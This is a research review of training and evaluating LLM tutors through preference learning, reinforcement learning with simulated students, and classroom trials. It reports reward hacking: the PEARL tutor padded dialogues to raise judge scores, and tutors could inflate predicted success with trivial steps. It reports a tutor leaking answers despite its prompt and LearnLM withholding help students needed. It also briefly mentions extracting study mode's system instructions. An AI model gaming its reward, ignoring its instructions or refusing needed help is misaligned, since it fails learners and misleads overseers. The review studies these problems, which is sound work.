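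The paper's overview lists 186 role-players and 248 reviewers, but its detailed description lists 168 and 228. Together, the two groups produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments.

Reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average of 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These figures are positions on a seven-point scale, not shares of reviewers. If 100% means "much better", 31% is close to "slightly better", and 13% is less than halfway from "about the same" to "slightly better".

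The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative, because LearnLM is that model with teaching data added. LearnLM's messages were also about a third longer, averaging 174 words to Gemini's 130. Modi and colleagues saw no clear relationship between length and perceived quality across the four models, although length often sways raters.

The experts who had played the students favored LearnLM less strongly than the reviewers did. They preferred it to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between it and the other two models. A smaller study in medicine had a similar result. Nine physician educators consistently preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro and rated its tutoring 6.1% better, whereas the 18 medical students who had held the conversations had no decisive preference. Guidance may seem better to someone reading it than to the person receiving it, as the Harvard physics students'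 ratings suggest. But in the larger study, each conversation had about three reviewers and only one role-player, so a small preference among the role-players was harder to detect.

In a sample of their explanations, 34% of those favouring LearnLM mentioned whether a tutor gave away answers, compared with 19% of those favouring another model. One role-player, however, found LearnLM too reluctant to give an answer when the student clearly needed one.

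All four models are long out of date, so the result is useful mainly as evidence about the method. Google had built some of LearnLM's improvements into Gemini 2.0 by the end of 2024. Later studies have tested LearnLM with simulated and real students.

### Preferences without teachers

Few research groups can pay hundreds of experts, so some have used language models to produce the comparisons. In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) aimed to train small models not to give answers immediately. They had GPT-4 play both student and tutor in conversations about biology. A smaller model, trained to imitate such conversations, also produced a tutor reply at each turn. Each tutor reply came with labels for its assessment of the student's answer, the action taken in response, and the current part of the problem. Whenever the two sets of labels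 differed, the researchers counted GPT-4's reply as the better one.

They then trained three small models on these pairs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. The table shows how often the models' records matched GPT-4's in conversations held out for testing.

| Model | Imitation only | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 74% | 71% | 72% |
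| Zephyr 7B | 23% | 73% | 72% | 75% |

In a separate test, the untrained models were more likely to give solutions than hints. Imitation training reduced this tendency, and preference training reduced it much more.

No person chose between these replies, although the paper calls its approach learning from human preferences. GPT-4 also supplied the records used as correct answers in the test. The experiment shows that preference training can make a small model follow GPT-4's tutoring decisions more closely, which is useful only if those decisions were good.

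In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) built more precise comparisons. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a wrong solution, and GPT-4.1 then made that reply worse in one way, such as adding a factual error, missing the student's misconception or revealing the final answer. Each pair therefore isolates the fault the model should avoid. Replies that GPT-4.1 had tried to make less clear were often just as good, so the researchers gave those pairs half weight. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate tutoring dialogues, then used DPO on about 29,000 pairs. They later added 20,000 pairs in which the worse reply contained wrong numbers.

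Ten students and professors compared replies to 35 dialogues. They preferred the final model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons, most often because GPT-5 had revealed the answer. They preferred it to the version trained only by imitation in just 35.3%, with ties allowed. Both figures are imprecise because each rests on about 35 comparisons. The benefit of adding preference training to imitation is much less clear here than in the results of Sonkar and colleagues, where GPT-4 set the standard.

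Factual accuracy was a larger problem. GPT-5 judged 96% of its own replies factually correct, compared with 70% of the final model's. A hint that refers to the wrong number may confuse a student more than a correct solution would. Preference training can also reduce accuracy. When Petukhova and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, its accuracy was 84% after imitation training and 67% after DPO. Google mixed its teaching data into ordinary training partly to avoid such losses.

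Automatic judges also differed in what they counted as teaching. GPT-5 classified 76% of its own correct replies as making the student's next step clear, while a small model trained to assess tutors classified 20% of the same replies this way. Petukhova and colleagues noticed that GPT-5's replies often contained the full solution, which leaves the student no next step.

### Letting the teacher choose the move

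*PIVOT* uses preference judgements to give teachers direct control over a tutor. The method leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and adds a learned vector, a list of numbers, to its internal activity while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer of the model, $v$ is the vector for a teaching move, and α sets how strongly the vector acts. The seven moves range from an open invitation to continue, such as "Go on", through hints, to stating the answer outright.

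To learn a vector for hints, the method has the model write many replies and an LLM judge label the move in each. It treats the replies that give hints as preferred and the rest as rejected, then adjusts the vector with a loss much like DPO's. Direct explanations are rejected here but preferred when the method learns the vector for explaining, so the training doesn't require a judgment about which move is better.

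At moderate strength, the model made the requested move in 81% to 89% of replies across three datasets. Stronger steering made replies less relevant and less fluent. In a trial, 30 mathematics teachers adjusted sliders that controlled six moves while the tutor talked to a simulated student. Afterwards, 22 preferred the steered conversation to one generated without steering, and three preferred the unsteered one. The comparison was biased towards steering because the teachers had adjusted the sliders until they were satisfied.

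The teachers used hints in every scenario, but turned to direct explanation more often when the student was passive or unsure. A reward that always ranked questions above explanations would have discouraged those explanations. But the sliders stayed fixed for the whole conversation, while a human tutor would change approach as the student made progress.

### Study modes and the off switch

Developers can also use instructions alone to change how a model teaches. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), teachers and learning scientists helped write system instructions that encourage students to take part, avoid overloading them and prompt them to reflect. Anthropic's Claude has a similar Learning Mode, which, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*, guides users with questions instead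 of answering directly. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, Willison (2025) reports getting study mode to output what appear to be its real instructions, which a teacher could copy and adapt.

In the Turkish experiment and the one by Li, Liu and Ye, a chatbot's instructions determined whether it lowered exam scores. OpenAI chose to build study mode with instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that study mode would behave inconsistently and make mistakes. Weldon, in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, quotes a student who noticed that as a conversation got longer, ChatGPT drifted away from the teaching style she had requested. Training like LearnLM's addresses this weakness by teaching a model to keep following its instructions over many turns.

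When OpenAI launched study mode, it said it planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it had learned what worked best. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) still described study mode as a set of system instructions. ChatGPT for Teens followed in August. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* calls it the default for accounts identified as under 18, and Pedro De Bruyckere's *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (2026) describes it as a collection of settings and filters rather than a separate chatbot. OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT* (October 2026) says that study mode works with every ChatGPT model and may sometimes give a direct answer. OpenAI may have done some relevant training without announcing it, but it has publicly described only instructions and controls added to general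 models.

A student can therefore often avoid study mode. At launch, nothing prevented students from switching it off, OpenAI told Education Week (2025). The company has since added some restraints. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that appear when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut, and Study Hours, when study mode is on by default. Some schools and universities can also require study mode in ordinary conversations. But Study Hours apply only to new conversations, so a student can return to an old one, and neither Study Hours nor a school's requirement covers other companies' chatbots.

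The benefit of a study mode depends on how much students use it. In the experiment by Li, Liu and Ye, the guided chatbot raised exam scores about 2.2 times as much as the standard one lowered them. If a student who used both got the average of the two effects, weighted by use, the guided chatbot would have to account for about 31% of use to cancel the harm. The real threshold could be higher, because students may switch to direct answers on the problems they would have learned most from.

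An off switch can also be useful, for example when a student who understands the method wants to check a result. Under the guidelines for LearnLM's scenarios, a tutor in a classroom should follow the teacher's instructions whatever the student asks. If someone is studying alone, the tutor may defer to the learner when the learner's request conflicts with its instructions.

Letting students turn study mode off could also distort later training. OpenAI intended to learn what works from student feedback, but students who turn the mode off give little feedback on it. If developers treated every switch-off as a failure, they would reward the tutor for asking less of its students.

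### What expert judgement leaves out

Experienced tutors are less likely than ordinary raters to choose a full solution merely because it is complete, or to overlook praise for a wrong answer. Written instructions stop raters with different aims from voting against each other. Using expert raters and written instructions should reduce the raters' shared error about learning, $b$ in the earlier formulas.

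How far they reduce it is unknown. LearnLM's reward measures how well a reply follows the instruction, so a tutor can score highly by carrying out a poor lesson plan. If the instruction is to give only hints, a fourth hint will score higher than an explanation, even when the student doesn't know what a bracket means, unless the teacher added an exception.

The evaluation of LearnLM has a related limit. Its reviewers read conversations with experts pretending to be students, so there was no real learning to judge. Modi and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how well their results translate into better learning outcomes. Petukhova and colleagues did not measure learning either, and neither did *PIVOT*.

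Researchers could test expert judgement by having human tutors rate conversations with real students, then checking whether the ratings predict what those students can do alone. If the ratings predicted this well, expert preferences would be an inexpensive substitute for testing. If they predicted it only moderately well, they might still help developers choose between two AI tutors, but optimising a policy heavily against them would be risky because the policy could exploit the experts' errors.

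OpenAI is building a system that could provide some of this evidence. It uses automatic grading of conversations, standard tests and, where schools supply them, exam scores. OpenAI intends to use these measurements to improve its models. A months-long study of the system with nearly 20,000 Estonian students was under way by March 2026.

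## Training tutors on estimated student outcomes

Another way to repair preference training is to reward the tutor for what the student can do after the dialogue, rather than for raters' judgements, because even expert raters have to predict how a reply will affect a student. Reinforcement learning on measured outcomes would need thousands of dialogues, each followed by a test, and few schools could supply them. Researchers therefore estimate the outcome with either a model that predicts students' answers or a simulated student.

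### Predicting the next answer

The nearest outcome to a tutor's reply is whether the student's next answer is right. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a tutor to raise that chance. They took dialogues from MathDial, in which teachers tutored a language model, and collected four possible replies at each point: the teacher's own, one from GPT-4o, and one from each of two small Llama models. A prediction model estimated the probability $y$ that the student would answer each reply correctly. GPT-4o also graded each reply on teaching principles, such as locating the mistake and withholding the final answer. With the grade $r$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score was

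$$s = w\,y + (1 - w)\,r,$$

where the weight $w$ was normally 0.5. If two replies differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring one became the preferred reply in a training pair. The researchers used about 9,700 of these pairs to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by DPO, so the method stayed the same and a calculation replaced the rater.

The predicted chance of a correct next answer was 65% for the trained tutor, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the teachers. The trained tutor scored 9.4 out of 10 for teaching, almost the same as GPT-4o. The teachers scored 7.0, partly because many of their replies were short and just asked the student to try again.

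The trained tutor did well mainly by asking for smaller steps. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total, which gave a predicted success rate of 59%. The trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2, which raised the prediction to 84%. Smaller steps can be good scaffolding, but a tutor can also raise the predicted success rate by asking questions the student can already answer. A student who wrote 2x + 3 = 14 can answer "What is 14 − 6?" without learning anything about brackets. The teaching grade limits this, but that grade generally fell when Scarlatos and colleagues gave more weight to the prediction.

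The 65% is also weak evidence, because the same prediction model was used both to train the tutor and to score it. GPT-3.5 played the students in MathDial, so even a perfect prediction model would only predict how an old language model behaves. Two university students compared 50 sets of replies and ranked the trained tutor's as the most likely to get a correct answer, but their rankings hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

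### Rewarding success after a whole dialogue

A reply can be useful even if the next answer is wrong, because a wrong answer can show the tutor where the trouble is. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore gave one reward for a whole dialogue. Their tutor was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion played the student. Training worked as follows:

1. The two models discussed a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns. Sometimes the student began with an attempted solution, and sometimes the tutor spoke first. They held eight separate dialogues about each problem.
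2. After each dialogue, the student model received the transcript and wrote eight full solutions. The share with the right answer was the solve-rate reward, $r_{\text{sol}}$.
3. An LLM judge checked the dialogue twice for answer leakage and twice for helpfulness. The teaching reward, $r_{\text{ped}}$, was 1 if all four verdicts were favourable and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO compared the eight dialogues and made the tutor's messages in the better ones more probable.

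The combined reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda.$$

A dialogue's reward is its solve rate, minus a penalty λ if the judge rejects it. (This λ is unrelated to the sycophancy penalty.) Suppose the tutor reveals that x = 4 in one dialogue, which the judge rejects, and all eight solutions are then correct. In another, which the judge accepts, the tutor only asks questions, and five of the eight are correct. The rewards are 1 − λ and 0.625, so leaking the answer gets the higher reward if λ is below 0.375. On a harder problem, where asking questions leads to only one correct solution in eight, leaking gets the higher reward if λ is below 0.875. If λ is greater than 1, every accepted dialogue gets a higher reward than every rejected one.

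One training run covered 16,000 dialogues on about 2,000 problems and cost roughly $400. The table shows results on 500 new problems, where a judge from a different model family checked for leaks.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate | Dialogues that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
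| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained without the solve-rate reward | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| Same model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Although its prompt said never to reveal the answer, the tutor trained with no penalty for doing so revealed it in nine dialogues out of ten. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced leakage by 64 percentage points, while the gain in solve rate fell by only about 5. Raising λ further to 1.5 reduced leakage by another 20 points, but the gain fell by almost 10 more. The figures don't change steadily between these values, probably because training runs differ by chance.

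Compared with the untrained model, the tutor at λ = 1.5 leaked far less and still raised the solve rate almost twice as much. Training can therefore improve a poor starting model on both measures, although versions of the trained tutor still trade one against the other. Without the solve-rate reward, the trained tutor leaked little but helped the simulated student even less than the untrained model had.

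LearnLM almost never leaked answers, but the student gained only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may withhold too much when students need direct help. Yet it got the highest score in the table from a separate model that rates teaching quality, even though the student's gain was among the smallest. Neither measure records learning, so they can't settle whether LearnLM was the best tutor or one of the worst.

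The judge's standards are also open to question. The helpfulness prompt calls for short messages and for the student to do most of the talking, so the judge would probably reject a worked example that a beginner needed. A leaked answer can also be mistaken for guidance. In a dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as a good example, someone has pressed a calculator's square-root key instead of its squaring key and got 9. The tutor states that the right key would have given 81, says it is not giving the answer away, and later congratulates the student on finding 81 alone. That answer is also wrong, because the number entered was 81 and squaring it gives 6,561.

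### Why a frozen student has not learned

The student model's parameters stay frozen throughout this training, and only its input changes. The rise in solve rate is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{problem, dialogue}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{problem}).$$

This measures how much the transcript helps a reader who has it open during the test. Without the transcript, the model would solve exactly as many problems as it did before reading it. A person who had learned the rule about brackets could use it the next day without notes.

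When the student is a frozen model, its solve rate before the dialogue is a fixed number that the tutor cannot affect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sherpa* that maximising improvement is then the same as maximising success after the dialogue. Subtracting the earlier solve rate from the later one therefore does not turn it into a learning gain.

The measure still has some value, because a confused explanation is unlikely to help the student model solve the problem. But it doesn't reward teaching that works by strengthening memory, because a model with the full transcript has nothing to recall. Training on this reward could therefore discourage tutors from using desirable difficulties. Testing the student model on a new equation, such as 3(x − 2) = 15, would at least remove the benefit of leaking x = 4, although the model would still have the explanation in view. Dinucu-Jianu and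 colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned.

### Combining several rewards

A single accept-or-reject verdict also gives a tutor little information about what to change. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores each dialogue on eight qualities: accuracy, control of leakage, completeness, mental load, guiding questions, encouraging students to reflect on their thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. The judge also sees a record of what the simulated student knew throughout the dialogue. The student takes no test afterwards, so the scores estimate the quality of the teaching rather than its result.

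When scores are averaged, a quality whose scores vary widely can outweigh the others. Suppose one dialogue scores 0.7 for controlling leakage and 0.1 for emotional support, while another scores 0.5 and 0.9. The second has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.4, although it leaked more. Chang and colleagues instead compare the dialogues on each quality separately, rescale the differences to a common size as GRPO does, and then take the average. The two dialogues now tie, because each is better on one quality. Rescaling can magnify trivial differences, so the method first rounds each score to one of five levels.

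Reinforcement learning raised the tutor's average across eight scores from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but the tutor learned to raise its scores by prolonging dialogues, which grew from about 7 rounds to 17. Simulated students don't get tired, so nothing in the reward discouraged long dialogues. After Chang and colleagues improved the averaging and added a length penalty, dialogues shrank back to 7 rounds and the average reached 92.9. The penalty lowered the score for guiding questions by almost 5 points, which suggests that some of the extra rounds had been useful.

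A judge from another company also scored the trained tutor higher than the original model, 84.2 to 69.1, so the improvement does not depend on the judge used in training. In blind comparisons, teachers chose the trained tutor, which has 30 billion parameters, over the original 66% of the time, counting ties as half. It won 43% of comparisons against GPT-5.1 and 41% against Gemini 3 Flash, two stronger general models given only instructions to teach.

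A single reward for a long dialogue doesn't show which messages helped. If the student eventually solves the equation, a good question in the second turn gets the same credit as a poor one in the fifth. Adak and colleagues describe a method by Shi and colleagues (2026) that instead simulates how the dialogue might continue after each possible message. It then builds preference pairs based on both the message itself and how well the continuations turn out. A question that leads to a wrong answer at first but a correct solution later can therefore be preferred. However, the estimate depends on the simulated student behaving realistically for several turns, and any errors carry over into the reward.

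### Simulated students with different needs

Training with one kind of student does little to teach a tutor to adapt. Xu and colleagues gave their simulated students different needs. One needs an explanation of what went wrong in the latest attempt, another needs the problem broken into parts, and another needs a comparison of two methods. A program checks each of the tutor's messages before the student receives it. If a message does not suit the student, the program withholds it and returns a fixed complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan. It also blocks any message that contains the final answer.

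Blocking leaks removes the reward for them, because an answer that never reaches the student cannot raise the solve rate. Blocking may also be better than a penalty. When Xu and colleagues added penalties for blocked messages, the tutor's score on the teaching tasks in MathTutorBench fell from 79% to as low as 66%. But the program blocks only the final answer, so a tutor could do all the algebra as far as 2x = 8 and leave the student to divide by 2.

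The simulated students solved 36% of the test problems alone, 49% after talking to an untrained tutor, and 53% after talking to one trained by the method of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. They solved 69% after talking to the tutor trained on students with varied needs. A tutor trained only on students without special needs reached 52%, so most of the improvement came from training on varied needs. Part of the advantage may come from learning to respond to the simulated students' complaints, and real students rarely state theirs so clearly.

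In a separate comparison, 96 high-school teachers judged which reply taught a student better. Excluding ties, they chose the trained tutor over the untrained one 80% of the time. This is encouraging, but the teachers were predicting learning from text. Training also lowered the tutor's score for locating a student's mistake from 37% to 30%, and the method of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues lowered it to 19%.

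Another approach is to model real individuals. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. Each person had left few records, so the researchers trained one model for each field on many people's records and then adapted a copy to each individual. They measured how closely each simulator matched the person's own answers (fidelity) and how readily it moved to the correct answer after a tutor's explanation (responsiveness).

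In chess, the simulators chose the same move as the real player 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the player. The simulators scored 0.91 out of 1 for responsiveness, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.72. Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves, matched the player's move 45% of the time but scored only 0.27 for responsiveness because it cannot read explanations.

The responsiveness score rewards a simulator for reaching the correct answer, whether or not the real person would have done so. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the explanations afterwards, so there is no record of how the real people reacted to them. Yang and colleagues argue, correctly, that a simulator that ignored guidance would be useless for training a tutor. But one that accepts nearly every correction could reward explanations that a real player would misunderstand.

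Yang and colleagues used a chess simulator to provide the reward for training a tutor by reinforcement learning. Expert players rated this tutor's advice as more accurate, better guided and more personal than advice from the same tutor before reinforcement learning, or from one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. The comparison with GPT-5.4 suggests that the choice of simulator affects the quality of the tutor. Yang and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and nobody measured whether players who received the advice improved.

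### How simulated students mislead

Adak and colleagues list five recurring faults in simulated students, all of which make a tutor look better than it is.

The simplest problem is false confusion. A language model playing a student who answered 5.5 to 2(x + 3) = 14 can usually solve the equation itself. It may act puzzled for a turn and then "understand" after almost any hint, so good and bad hints appear to work equally well. The prompt that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their simulated student also told it to collaborate with the teacher because it would face a scored test, which a real student who wants to go to bed may not do.

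The model playing the student may also supply a step that neither the tutor nor the imagined student provided, and the tutor then gets credit for it. Researchers limit this by using weak models and hard problems. Even so, the student model used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues could already solve about a quarter of their problems, and a longer conversation might help it just by giving it more space to reason. Comparing the trained tutor with one that only wrote "Check your work" would show how much of the gain came from teaching.

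Student profiles can leak in a similar way. Researchers often give the model playing the student a hidden description, such as "multiplies only the first term in a bracket", which the tutor is supposed to discover. If the simulated student says that it tends to forget the second term, the tutor can seem skilled at diagnosis without having diagnosed anything.

A judge and a simulated student may share biases, especially if both are versions of the same language model. If both are biased towards long, orderly explanations, the student will do better after reading them and the judge will rate them highly, so the two results will look like independent evidence that the explanations are good. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but does not remove it, because many models are trained on similar text.

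Finally, simulated students may not learn the way real students do. They don't get bored, forget last week's lesson, or lose confidence after three failed attempts. A reward based on them cannot train a tutor to judge when to stop for the day or return to an earlier topic.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how far simulated students differ from real ones, using online mathematics conversations between human tutors and middle-school students. At each point, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the student had written. The table compares GPT-4.1, using a prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with a much smaller Llama model trained on real conversations by imitation and then DPO.

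| Match with the real student's message | GPT-4.1 with a prompt | Llama trained on real students |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message, such as an answer or a question | 50% | 68% |
| Both correct or both incorrect | 59% | 58% |
| Same mistake, when the real student made one | 2% | 5% |

GPT-4.1 matched the students' correctness about as well as the trained model did, but only because both GPT-4.1 and the students mostly gave right answers. It almost never reproduced the students' mistakes. Giving it a summary of how the student behaved in the same conversation raised the share of mistakes it reproduced to only 19%. A tutor that trains with such simulated students gets little practice with the errors real students make.

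The simulated students also wrote differently from real ones. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven, even when given a real conversation as an example. When a tutor asked whether a student was ready to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Prompted models asked for information too often and went off topic too rarely. The trained model came closer, but its messages were too short, at about two words, and it did not capture differences between individual students.

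A simulator can't match a student's messages perfectly, because the same student might write something else on another day. It can be useful without sounding like a student, but it has to rank tutors' replies in the same order as real students' later results would. Scarlatos and colleagues did not test this ranking, and a simulator that imitates students' messages well could still respond wrongly to a new kind of hint.

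Researchers could check whether results from simulated students hold for real ones by testing several tutors with both. In *Learning to Prompt*, an advantage seen in simulation disappeared with real students. Such checks are rare. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, ten measured learning in real students, and only one tested whether it lasted or transferred to new material. One of the ten, by Chung and colleagues, used reinforcement learning in a high school to choose the next practice problem, not the tutor's words.

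## What trials with real students show

Trials of AI tutors with real students nearly always test a whole product: a language model that a company has already trained on preferences, instructions on how to teach, and a course that gives students some reason to use the tutor. If students with the tutor learn more or less than others, any of these parts could be the cause. To isolate the effect of RLHF, a trial would need to compare groups of students whose tutors differ only in their training, and none of the main trials so far has done this. These trials can still show whether tutors built on preference-trained models help students learn, and under what conditions.

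### Gains from short, organised sessions

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had Harvard physics students take one lesson in an active-learning class and another at home with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. The study had 194 students and the tutor ran on GPT-4, according to *The emerging evidence on AI tutoring* (2025). Oreopoulos and Low (2026) write in *One Click Away* that students gained roughly twice as much from the tutor as from the class, on a test straight after each lesson.

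Active classes were a strong comparison for the tutor, because students in the earlier Harvard experiment had learned more from them than from lectures. But studying alone at home differs from attending a class in many ways besides what the tutor writes. KQED reports that the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the result doesn't show whether students would have used the tutor on their own initiative.

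In 2025, Google tested LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes the trial. Some students always received a pre-written hint when they got the first question of a unit wrong. The others entered a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random each time. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the student saw it. The table shows how often students then answered correctly.

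| Help after a wrong answer | Same question again | Any later question on the topic, including the repeat | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best evidence of learning, because students answered that question on new material without help. In that column, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so a small disadvantage remains possible. It led hints by 10 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

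The supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with at most one or two characters changed. When they reviewed the drafts they had edited, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They most often edited for pace (44% of edits), because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. One supervisor imitated a typical student: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" LearnLM was instructed to ask guiding questions, and its training to follow instructions may have encouraged it to keep asking them.

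The supervisors corrected this during the trial, so the results reflect the combined work of LearnLM and its supervisors. The trial also had no group using Gemini without the teaching data, so it cannot show what training on that data added.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode with over 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. One group studied with Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated overviews turned off. Two other groups each used a version of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. Students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

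These are early results from OpenAI, which makes study mode. It counted everyone who was offered study mode, however little they used it, so keen users alone cannot explain the microeconomics result. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain could have come from having any chatbot rather than from study mode's instructions.

### Changing the practice problems but not the chatbot

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, varied only how a tutoring system set the difficulty of practice problems. Students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course with the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. Half practised on a fixed series of problems that ran from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each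 problem from four levels.

The algorithm works in a loop:

1. It keeps many guesses about the student's starting level, speed of learning and highest achievable performance.
2. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student needed and how productive the student's conversation with the chatbot was.
3. The algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that fit this evidence.
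4. It simulates many possible series of problems, finds the one with the best predicted performance, sets the first problem from that series, and starts again.

This is reinforcement learning on an estimated outcome, like the training with simulated students, but new evidence from a real student corrects the estimate after every problem. The reinforcement learning controls only the choice of problem, so it doesn't change the chatbot's wording.

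At the end of the course, 770 students sat a written exam without devices. Those who had the adaptive series scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. Chung and colleagues equate this to between six and nine months of schooling. That conversion assumes students normally gain 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year, which may not hold for a first course in Python. The adaptive series raised beginners' scores by 0.22 standard deviations but made almost no difference for students who already knew some Python.

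Both groups solved nearly the same number of problems, but the adaptive group made more attempts and spent longer on the platform. In a statistical analysis, the extra time accounts for almost all of the effect on scores, though Chung and colleagues caution that something they did not measure could have raised both time and scores. An LLM judge also rated the adaptive group's conversations with the chatbot as more productive, with more requests for explanations and fewer for answers. Both groups used the same chatbot, so students' use of a preference-trained model can improve without changing the model.

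### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The most unfavourable result comes from Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. In autumn 2025 they randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would add an AI assistant to their courses, comparing instructors who taught the same or similar subjects. The courses enrolled 2,379 undergraduates. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used materials each instructor selected.

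Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and participation in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. A newer version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates that grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, though this result is less certain (p < 0.10). Grades fell more than twice as much for students whose parents had not gone to college as for other students. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

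In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that many of the original paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. Only about 15% of students who had access used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. By default it answered questions directly, and only two instructors had its tutoring mode on at the end of the term. Bartanen finds it implausible that a tool so few students used could have had such large effects.

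A rough calculation supports the objection. If the whole effect came from using the assistant, a fall of 0.29 standard deviations across all students would mean that the 15% who used it lost about 1.9 standard deviations each, often after a single session. That would drop an average student below about 97% of the class.

*Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026), a commentary hostile to AI in schools, reports that grades fell even among students who never opened the assistant, and suggests that its presence may have made AI use seem permitted. Students might then have turned to other chatbots. The drop could also be due to chance, because only 30 instructors were randomised and instructors usually decide grades themselves. In either case, the trial provides little evidence about tutoring. Liu and colleagues limit their findings to the assistant as the university set it up, and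 do not extend them to tutors that guide students more.

Liu also took part in a study with a more encouraging result, described by Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. About 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, a mathematics website where teachers assign problems and an AI tutor helps by text, voice and drawing. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so keener students may simply have practised more. Half of the students reached two problems a week, an unusually high share for educational software, perhaps because their teachers had assigned the work.

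### A tutor that students seldom asked

In 2023, the non-profit education website Khan Academy launched Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students who were behind in mathematics already attended short daily sessions. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and other software.

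Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.14 for students who took part throughout the second year. The program cost about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain may be worth paying for. But earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor implies a similar gain for each hour of practice. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so Khanmigo may have contributed, but Khan Academy practice could explain the gains without it.

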